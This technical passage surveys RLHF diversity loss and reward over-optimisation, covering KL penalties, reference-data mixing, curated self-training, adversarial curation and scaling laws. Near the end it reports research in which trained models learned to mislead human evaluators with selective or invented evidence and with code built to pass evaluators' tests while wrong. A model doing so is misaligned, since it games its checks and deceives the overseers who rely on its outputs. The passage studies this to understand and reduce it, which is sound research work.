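The KL penalty, at strength 0.001, preserved most of the original diversity but removed more than half of the PickScore gain. Flow-GRPO also leaves the starting noise unchanged, so its penalised optimum has the bias described above. The entropy bonus increased diversity somewhat, even though it cannot change the entropy. It probably added noise to the updates and slowed training, since quality also fell.

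The diversity score runs from the worst method to the best, so Flow-GRPO's 0.047 does not mean that it lost 95% of its variety. The underlying measures fell less. Variance in the representation of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, dropped from 104.8 to 84.2. The Vendi Score, which is meant to estimate the effective number of distinct pictures, dropped from 13.5 to 7.2 when computed from CLIP's representation. One reported Vendi Score is 0.85, but the standard version can't fall below 1, so the scaling is unclear and it is safer to use these scores to compare methods than to count pictures.

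### Rewarding visible differences

The last two rows of the table use a remedy that *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* calls perceptual entropy. At each step, the method turns the noisy sample $x'$ and the centre $m$ of its random move into pictures, and passes both through a vision network $\phi$. It then adds a bonus to the reward in proportion to

$$\frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(m)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,dt}.$$

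The bonus is large when the random part of a step makes a difference that the vision network can detect. The amount of noise is unchanged, but the model is now rewarded for letting it affect the picture's appearance. Optimising the bonus as a separate loss made training unstable, so the method adds it to the reward before GRPO compares the samples in a group. Computing the bonus adds only 1% to 3% to training time.

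Despite its name, this quantity is not a true entropy, because it omits the correction for how the vision network stretches and squeezes space. It also measures the effect of noise at individual steps, while users who ask for several pictures care about differences between the finished results. The quantity could be high without visible variety if a model learned to make $\phi$ react to noise in ways that people would not notice.

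The measured gains are nevertheless large. With a weight of 0.10 and DINO as the vision network, perceptual entropy matched the KL penalty's PickScore and had a diversity score of 0.989, against 0.599 for the KL penalty. Some of that lead comes from measures based on DINO, whose representation the method directly optimised. On the CLIP-based Vendi Score, a more independent check, perceptual entropy preserved nearly all of the original model's variety, scoring 13.2 against 13.5 for the original and 12.3 for the KL penalty.

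With a weight of 0.05 and PickScore's own vision network, perceptual entropy scored higher than plain Flow-GRPO on average quality and slightly higher than the KL penalty on diversity. The comparison somewhat favours perceptual entropy, because its weight was tuned over three values while the KL penalty is reported at only one strength. A weaker KL penalty would probably have allowed a higher reward with less variety, but the table doesn't include one, so we can't tell how close it would have come to perceptual entropy.

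## Mixing reference data into each round

A developer can keep a model close to a reference by training each round on a mix of reference samples and curated ones. The reference samples can come from the original training data or from a frozen copy of the pretrained model. This method needs only samples, not a measure of the model's distance from the reference, so it suits image models whose probabilities are hard to compute. Developers can also mix data this way unintentionally, when they train on web data that contains both human work and AI images that users selected.

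Ferbach and colleagues write $\lambda$ for the ratio of curated to reference data. A model that fits the blend perfectly ends the round at

$$p_{N+1}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,p_0(x) + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,p_N(x)\,H_N(x),$$

where $H_N$ is the multiplier that results when users choose among $K$ candidates. The second term can't be negative, so every output keeps at least $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its reference probability, whatever the reward. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, no output can lose more than half. The forward KL divergence therefore never exceeds $\log(1+\lambda)$.

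### Adding probabilities or multiplying them

A KL penalty toward the original model also blends each round's result with the reference, but it multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. With exponential weights, the penalised round from the earlier section can be written as

$$p_{N+1}(x) \propto \big(p_N(x)\,e^{r(x)}\big)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;p_0(x)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}.$$

This is a geometric average, which is small if either factor is small, so an output with a very low reward can become extremely rare. In the arithmetic blend, the reference term keeps that output's probability from falling below a fixed share of its reference probability.

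Zhao and colleagues derive the limit of the arithmetic blend for an unlimited number of candidates. Writing $w = e^r$ for the weight and $c$ for the average weight in the limit itself, their formula rearranges to

$$p(x) = \frac{(c/\lambda)\,p_0(x)}{\Lambda - w(x)}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{(1+\lambda)\,c}{\lambda}.$$

This has the same form as the target under a forward KL penalty, with $w$ in place of the reward and a penalty strength of $c/\lambda$. Mixing in reference data is thus a way of applying a forward penalty without calculating one. The table compares the two kinds of blend in the four-output example, where the answers start at 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% and D is the best. The settings give both a mean reward of 0.869:

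| Method | A | B | C | D | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.185$ | 1.4% | 12.5% | 54.7% | 31.4% | 59% |
| 10% reference data | 7.9% | 7.5% | 14.8% | 69.8% | 48% |

As with a forward penalty, the blend keeps more of A and makes up for it with D. The floor applies to bad outputs as well as good ones. If half of the reference model's answers are wrong and half of the training data come from it, at least a quarter of the new model's answers will be wrong, however many rounds follow.

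### How far the blend can move

Ferbach and colleagues prove two results for a model that starts at the reference. The first is that the average of $e^r$ stays above its reference value in every later round:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_N}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{r}] + \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^3}\cdot\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The increase comes from the variance of $e^r$, which shrinks to zero when the model trains on curated data alone. The floor prevents this because the model always contains a fixed share of the reference distribution, so some variance always remains.

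The second result limits the reverse KL divergence. Suppose no output is currently more than $M$ times as likely as under the reference. Curation among $K$ candidates can multiply its probability by at most $K$, so after the next round the ratio is at most $(1+\lambda K M)/(1+\lambda)$. This is no larger than $M$ if $M = 1/(1-\lambda(K-1))$, so the ratio can never pass that value. Averaging the log ratios gives

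$$\mathrm{KL}(p_N\,\|\,p_0) \le -\log\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big), \qquad \text{provided } \lambda < \frac{1}{K-1}.$$

With four candidates and $\lambda = 0.2$, one sixth of the data is curated, no output can become more than 2.5 times as likely as it was, and the bound on the divergence is 0.92 nats. The ratio of each output's new probability to its old one must also stay above 5/6, and these ratios must average one under the reference. The bound is very loose, because the largest divergence that meets all these constraints is 0.09 nats.

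The condition on $\lambda$ requires reference data to make up more than half of each round's training set if users choose between two outputs, more than three quarters if they choose among four, and more than 90% if they choose among ten. This much reference data limits the gain in reward. In the four-output example, a training set that is five-sixths reference data would raise the mean reward from 0.335 to only 0.364, even with unlimited candidates.

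Ferbach and colleagues do not show that the process converges, but Zhao and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, it converges to a single limit from any starting model. With four candidates and one-sixth curated data, the distance to that limit falls by at least a third each round. They also show that reference data remove the extreme sensitivity to reward errors that occurs with curated data alone. In the same setting, an error of at most 0.1 in every reward shifts at most 5% of the probability. Nobody has yet established whether the process always converges with less reference data and a finite number of candidates.

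With unlimited candidates, Zhao and colleagues need less reference data, and any positive amount is enough if the reference model has a nonzero probability of producing a top-scoring output. But when images vary continuously, the single best image can have probability zero, and the mix then needs a minimum amount of reference data. For example, if practically every reference image has half the maximum weight, the formula works only if reference data make up more than half of the total. With 10% reference data, extending the same calculation puts 80% of the probability in a shrinking neighbourhood of the best image. A small amount of reference data therefore guarantees that the old outputs survive, but most of the model's probability can still collapse.

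Even a small amount of reference data does work well against random drift among equally good outputs. In the earlier example of two tied answers and 64 samples a round, about 21% of the initial variety remained on average after 100 rounds. If a tenth of each round's samples come from a reference that gives both answers equally often, the average levels off at about 92%, because an answer that disappears by chance soon returns.

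### Rewarding a classifier's confidence

In their main test of mixing, Ferbach and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 run that rewarded a classifier's confidence, but set $\lambda = 1/2$, which gave real photographs two thirds of the training weight. The class proportions stayed roughly uniform, whereas they had grown steadily more unequal in the original run, which trained only on curated images. The average reward rose before levelling off. The Fréchet inception distance changed much less than in the original run, where it had risen sharply. Precision improved in both runs, but more without the real photographs, so mixing them in seems to have limited the gain in image quality.

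The theorem on KL divergence covers this experiment only if users choose between two candidates, since $\lambda = 1/2$ is too large for three. The floor applies either way. Each class makes up 10% of the real photographs, so a model that fits the blend perfectly must give each at least 6.7%. The near-uniform proportions therefore result mostly from how much real data the team used, and they are less informative than the finding that the reward still rose.

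### When users want different things

Zhao and colleagues' model of disagreement does not preserve variety without reference data, because differences between users average out into one score. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, reach a different conclusion by modelling two groups with separate rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. A user from the first group makes the choice with probability $q$, and one from the second group otherwise. With unlimited candidates, a round gives

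$$p_{N+1}(x) = p_N(x)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_N}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_N}[e^{r_2}]}\right).$$

Zhao and colleagues add independent noise to each candidate, so one set of candidates mixes many tastes, whereas here one user judges the whole set by one taste. If the outputs that the first group likes become rare, $\mathbb{E}_{p_N}[e^{r_1}]$ falls and those that remain get a larger boost, because that group's users keep finding and choosing them. This stops the outputs from disappearing.

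Falahati and colleagues prove that if each group strongly dislikes the other's favourites, the outputs split between the two sets of favourites in proportions close to $q$ and $1-q$. They point out that this split is also a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise. If a share $a$ of the outputs goes to the first group's favourites, that group's gain is proportional to $a$ and the other's to $1-a$. The Nash solution maximises the weighted product $a^q(1-a)^{1-q}$, which is largest at $a = q$.

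The result depends heavily on the number of candidates. Suppose every user picks a favourite of their own group whenever the set contains one. The first group's favourites then go from a share $a$ to

$$q\big(1-(1-a)^K\big) + (1-q)\,a^K.$$

When $a$ is tiny this is about $qKa$, so a minority's favourites survive only if $q$ is greater than $1/K$. The table shows their eventual share of the outputs. In the last column, each group's reward is only 1 lower for the other group's favourites:

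| Minority's share of users | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | Unlimited | Unlimited, weaker tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 12% | 30% | 7% |
| 40% | 0% | 32% | 40% | 28% |
| 50% | stays at its starting share | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With pairs of images, the larger group of users eventually takes over completely. With sets of four, as on Midjourney, a group must include more than a quarter of users to keep any share.

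A compromise can also displace both favourites. For two equal groups with strong tastes and unlimited candidates, the update gives all the probability to a compromise output if both groups rate it within about 0.69 of their favourite. Falahati and colleagues' theorem assumes there are no such outputs, but their experiment with points on a plane shows the effect. When the two groups' favourite points were less than about 2 units apart, the model moved to a single region between them. Even when both favourites remain, the outputs in each group's region concentrate on those that score best for that group. Two rewards therefore preserve two peaks, which may be much less variety than the original model had.

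Falahati and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 over 25 rounds, using no real photographs after the initial training. Each preference rewarded one class. The effective number of classes below is the exponential of the class entropy:

| Preferences | Class entropy | Effective classes | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.032 | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Two, split 10/90 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 90.1 |
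| Two, split 30/70 | 0.036 | 1.0 | 83.2 |
| Two, split 40/60 | 0.791 | 2.2 | 80.2 |
| Two, equal | 1.098 | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Three, equal | 1.357 | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| Five, equal | 1.687 | 5.4 | 35.9 |

Balanced preferences clearly preserved more classes. But a preference that made 30% of the choices ended up with almost no images, although a proportional split would have given an entropy of 0.61. Having only two or three candidates per choice would explain this, since a 30% minority then loses everything. The run with two equal preferences kept more than two effective classes, which suggests that unrewarded classes had not yet disappeared.

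In a language experiment, the team retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B for 30 rounds on its own answers, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Using only one reward made the other quality worse. Choosing between the two at random kept both qualities at competitive levels. It also left about 60% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47% to 49% for a single reward. Perplexity on held-out text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose by about 6, compared with 8 to 9 for a single reward. These results support using both rewards but are weak evidence for the theory of separate peaks, because one answer can be both helpful and safe. The team did not compare choosing a reward at random with adding the two together.

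### When some users are hostile

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. The update has the same form as for two groups of users, with the attackers as the second group, so the mechanism that protects a minority's taste can also protect an attack.

Wei and Zhang show that the attack's effect depends on the covariance between $e^r$ for genuine users and $e^{\tilde r}$ for attackers. Genuine users' average reward still rises if the covariance is positive, but this is no longer guaranteed if it is negative, even with real data mixed in. A negative covariance doesn't prove that the reward will fall, so the experiments matter more here.

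For CIFAR-10, users were assumed to rate the ten classes from 10 for airplanes down to 1 for trucks. The attack flipped 20% of the recorded preferences, using gradients to find the most damaging ones. Over repeated rounds, the model began to produce mostly the classes that users liked least. Flipping 20% at random did less harm. The model still produced a reasonable number of airplanes and cars, although results varied a lot between runs.

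Adding real photographs moved the class proportions back toward those of the real data, but not toward what users preferred. Wei and Zhang conclude that real data fail to defend against the attack. That is right if the aim is to satisfy users, but real data still limit the damage. If the classes are equally common in the real data, those data alone would have an average rating of 5.5, and a mix that is five sixths real must average between 4.75 and 6.25 whoever does the curating. Honest curation without real photographs reached 6.36 in its first round, so a mix with enough real data to contain the attack would also prevent most of the improvement that honest users could bring.

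## How true quality changes as a learned reward is optimised

A learned reward model only estimates what people want, so an output can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it. Training makes both kinds of output more likely. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often someone who has overestimated what the item is worth.

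### Selecting for errors

In the simplest case the proxy reward is $s = g + e$, where $g$ is the gold reward and $e$ is an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. Among outputs with the same proxy reward, the average gold reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid s] = \mathbb{E}[g] + \big(s-\mathbb{E}[s]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

If the gold reward and the error have equal variance, an unusually high score is on average half quality and half error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the formula for this fraction and point out that it is always positive. Errors of this kind therefore reduce the gain in gold reward but cannot turn it into a loss.

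Best-of-n sampling is the easiest method to check this with. It draws $n$ outputs from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. To find how far this moves the model, replace each output by its quantile $u$, the share of the reference model's outputs that score no higher. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws falls below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so its density is $n\,u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence from the reference model is the average logarithm of that density:

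$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ draws. With $n = 1{,}000$ this is $6.908 - 0.999$, or about 5.9 nats.

Many papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. If a model has only two possible outputs, both equally likely, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when the $n$ draws are unlikely to include the same output twice, which is usually true of long texts.

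The next table applies best-of-n to the normal case, with both variances equal to 1 and both averages equal to 0:

| Samples | KL (nats) | Proxy reward of the winner | Gold reward of the winner | Gold reward if the proxy were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

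The outputs keep improving, but the proxy reward is twice the gold reward in every row, so the developer increasingly overestimates how good they are.

The target distribution of a KL penalty behaves the same way. The earlier approximation for weak tilts, a reward gain of $\sqrt{2V\cdot\mathrm{KL}}$ where $V$ is the variance of the reward, is exact at any strength when rewards are normally distributed. In the example $V$ is 2, which gives a proxy gain of $2\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and a gold gain of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The gold reward therefore keeps rising linearly with the square root of the KL divergence.

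The proxy's ability to rank candidates does fade among the best ones. In the example, its correlation with the gold reward is 0.71 over all outputs, 0.30 among the top 1% by proxy reward, and 0.22 among the top 0.01%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal errors this correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. They call this a very weak case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

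A falling gold reward must therefore have another cause. Heavy-tailed errors, which the next section covers, are one candidate. Another is that training moves the model toward outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

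### The first measurements

Tracing the gold reward through a training run takes a very large number of judgements, which would be expensive to collect from people, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They set aside a tenth for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a policy-gradient method. The main runs had no KL penalty.

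The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. This $\beta$ is not the penalty strength.

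Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the gold reward is highest at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, so the gold reward is highest at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$, where it equals $\beta d$.

Both curves are fairly flat near the top. At twice the optimal KL divergence, best-of-n loses 17% of its maximum gain and reinforcement learning loses 8%. The gain disappears at 4 times the optimal divergence for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

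The reinforcement-learning peak is hard to locate because it depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. It is at 7.4 nats if the ratio is 2 and at 11 nats if the ratio is 2.2. But a developer who stopped at 7.4 nats when the true peak was at 11 would lose less than 2% of the gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve is less secure, because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, which can't be right. Nobody derived either curve from a theory of reward-model errors. Gao and colleagues suggest that independent noise lowers $\alpha$, and that the $\beta$ term comes mostly from outputs outside the reward model's training data. The first suggestion is consistent with the straight line of the normal case. They inferred the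 second from the shape of the curves, without testing it separately.

Khalaf and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect a single peak. Their theorem states that, for any bounded gold reward, the gold reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. This is true if the average gold reward, as a function of the proxy reward, has at most one turning point, but it is not true in general. Suppose an output is good only if its proxy reward lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The chance of a good output is then 40% with one sample, 61% with three, 7% with 30 and 95% with 3,000, so it turns twice. The condition on the average gold reward seems plausible for averages over many prompts, but individual prompts can be much less regular.

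Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten samples scored by a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34, and the highest-scoring of 30,000 was about a pothole, with 0.55.

### Larger proxies, more data and larger models

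True quality peaked higher with larger proxies, and the fitted coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit every proxy with the same $\alpha$ and a $\beta$ that fell with proxy size. A larger proxy therefore helped mainly by delaying and softening the decline.

More preference data also raised the gold reward, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. Guessing would give a validation loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes through the same comparisons gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

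Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. They tested only these two sizes, so size could still matter more over a wider range.

Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also began to fall at a much higher KL divergence. A KL budget that suits one method is therefore a poor guide for another. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could typically reach a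 KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

Developers can also collect new preferences partway through and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that every new reward model has the same coefficients and that the distances $d$ add up. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages then gives a gold reward of

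$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k),$$

which is $\beta d\log k$ more than a single stage. If every stage ran to its own peak, the total gain would be $k$ times as large, which clearly can't continue for long. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations with a gold model in which over-optimisation did shrink from one iteration to the next, but the improvement began to level off after three.

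### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods skip the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the penalised target, $p^*\propto p_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, for the reward gives

$$r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)} + \text{constant},$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty strength again. The language model's own log ratios can therefore serve as rewards. DPO adjusts the model until these rewards predict which answer people preferred in each pair, and the constant cancels because only differences matter.

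Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, that over-optimisation occurs even without a separate proxy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. As a stand-in for the gold reward, GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with reference summaries from the dataset. The model's win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Many runs with weak penalties did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

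The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Model size probably mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the language model also acts as the reward model, so a larger language model is also a larger reward model.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form they had found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The data support a rise followed by a fall more strongly than they support either formula.

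Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the preference data constrain the model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which are equally likely under the reference model. One person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probability, so it is the same for a model that gives them 50% each and one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, although nobody has judged C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many answers are unjudged, like C. In a toy problem with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

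This also helps explain why the usual training statistics were of little use as a warning. Among models of the same size, accuracy at predicting the recorded preferences had no clear relationship with summary quality.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their mathematical model, every possible response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses and can move at most $K$ nats from a base model that knows nothing about the rewards. The gain in average gold reward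 is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain once by $K$ and once by $M$. For $K$, recall that the penalised objective equals $\beta\log Z$ minus a term that cannot be negative. With $\beta = 1$, this means that for any function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{new}}}[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,p_0) + \log\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

Let $f$ be $t$ times the amount by which the chosen response's gold reward exceeds $\mu$. The base model's choice does not depend on reward, so its gold reward is normal and the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ shows that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

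The bound for $M$ comes from counting the responses in the comparisons. There are at most $2M$, of which at most $2pM$ are relevant to a prompt on average. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected gold reward is $\mu$. The developer can therefore at best pick the highest of about $2pM$ normal draws, for an expected gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

A construction that compares every pair within a small set of responses comes within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of this upper bound when $K$ and the amount of relevant data are large. It works even if the comparisons are noisy. The bound's growth rate is therefore essentially right for this model.

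Aouad and colleagues advise setting the KL budget in proportion to $\log(pM)$. With $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.001$ and 300,000 comparisons, the data support about 6.4 nats and a gain of at most 3.58. Each tenfold increase in comparisons supports about 2.3 more nats, so 3 million would support 8.7 nats and a gain of at most 4.17. The advice doesn't give an absolute budget, because $p$ is idealised and a developer would have no obvious way to measure it.

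The theory also explains why gold reward can plateau rather than fall. Its proxy assigns each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so the proxy and gold rewards agree on average whichever responses the model produces. Exceeding the budget then increases KL divergence without changing gold reward, as with normal noise. The warning that a larger budget risks over-optimisation applies to real reward models, whose errors are more harmful.

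A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold rewards and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, and used each proxy to score 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting the responses in proportion to $e^{s/\beta}$, which approximates the target of a KL penalty. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that any amount of optimisation achieved.

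The table shows how well four formulas fitted these peak rewards under reweighting, with 1 being a perfect fit. In the rows with noisy labels, the gold model's preferences were drawn at random, and the better response was more likely to win when the reward gap was larger. This changed about a third of the labels.

| Proxy | Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
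| 0.6B | Clean | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | Clean | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Best-of-n gave very similar figures. The results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, so a developer should expect steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker, because the two are almost linear functions of each other over this range. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with clean labels but did not distinguish the two formulas for the smallest one.

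These fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice on budgets rests more on the theory. Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. The formula fitted well even though gold rewards were visibly skewed rather than normal in the four prompts they examined, which is encouraging. They did not train a language model against the proxies or use human preferences, and they list both as future work.

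### What a synthetic gold model leaves out

In the riddle example, the gold model rated the pothole answer above the correct answer, "A sponge". The gold model defines what counts as good in these experiments, so its mistakes don't show up in the results. Proxy and gold models may also share mistakes, particularly when they have similar designs, as in Gao and colleagues' study. Optimising the proxy would then look safer than it is.

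Synthetic labels can also be unrealistically consistent. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), training on human preferences led to over-optimisation, but training on simple simulated feedback from GPT-4 did not, which would have suggested that developers could safely optimise for much longer. Adding random noise and varying the simulated annotators brought the over-optimisation back. Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation even with perfectly consistent labels, so it can occur without noise, but leaving noise out can hide it.

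A more serious gap is that human approval can itself be a poor proxy for true quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished three rewards: whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator approves it, and the score used in training. A synthetic experiment reduces these to two. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. For question answering, they used two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on human judgements of this task. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how the evaluators checked code.

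| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluator error rate | Change in approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | +23.5 points |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | +24.1 points |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The question-answering models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that could pass the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. Evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more of these errors, but developers often collect preferences under similar time pressure. A gold model that perfectly imitated Wen and colleagues' evaluators would have scored all three models as improved.

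## When a KL penalty prevents over-optimisation and when it fails

A KL penalty could reduce over-optimisation by stopping the model closer to the reference model, or by improving its outputs at the same distance from the reference model. In the best-known test, it only stopped the model closer.

### A penalty that worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty strength while training their language model against a proxy of the same size. The gold reward depended only on the model's KL divergence from its starting point. With a stronger penalty, training settled at a smaller divergence, but the gold reward there was no higher than in an unpenalised run at the same divergence. Stopping the unpenalised run early would have given the same result.

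At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward, as theory predicts, but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. Gao and colleagues therefore used no penalty in their main runs.

They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the model from a recent version of itself, which slows its drift from the original model. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

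The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states the opposite, that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence, although training may need more steps to reach that divergence. Results might differ because over-optimisation can depend on the path training takes as well as the KL divergence it reaches, as the reference resets of Ackermann and colleagues suggest.

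### Errors unrelated to quality

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines which kinds of reward error a KL penalty can handle. It writes the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, $s = g + e$. One theorem assumes that the error is independent of the gold reward and that both have light tails, meaning roughly that very large values become rare at least exponentially fast. Under these assumptions, if the gold reward has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

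A short calculation shows why independence helps so much. The target distribution multiplies each output's reference probability by

$$\exp(s/\beta) = \exp(g/\beta)\,\exp(e/\beta).$$

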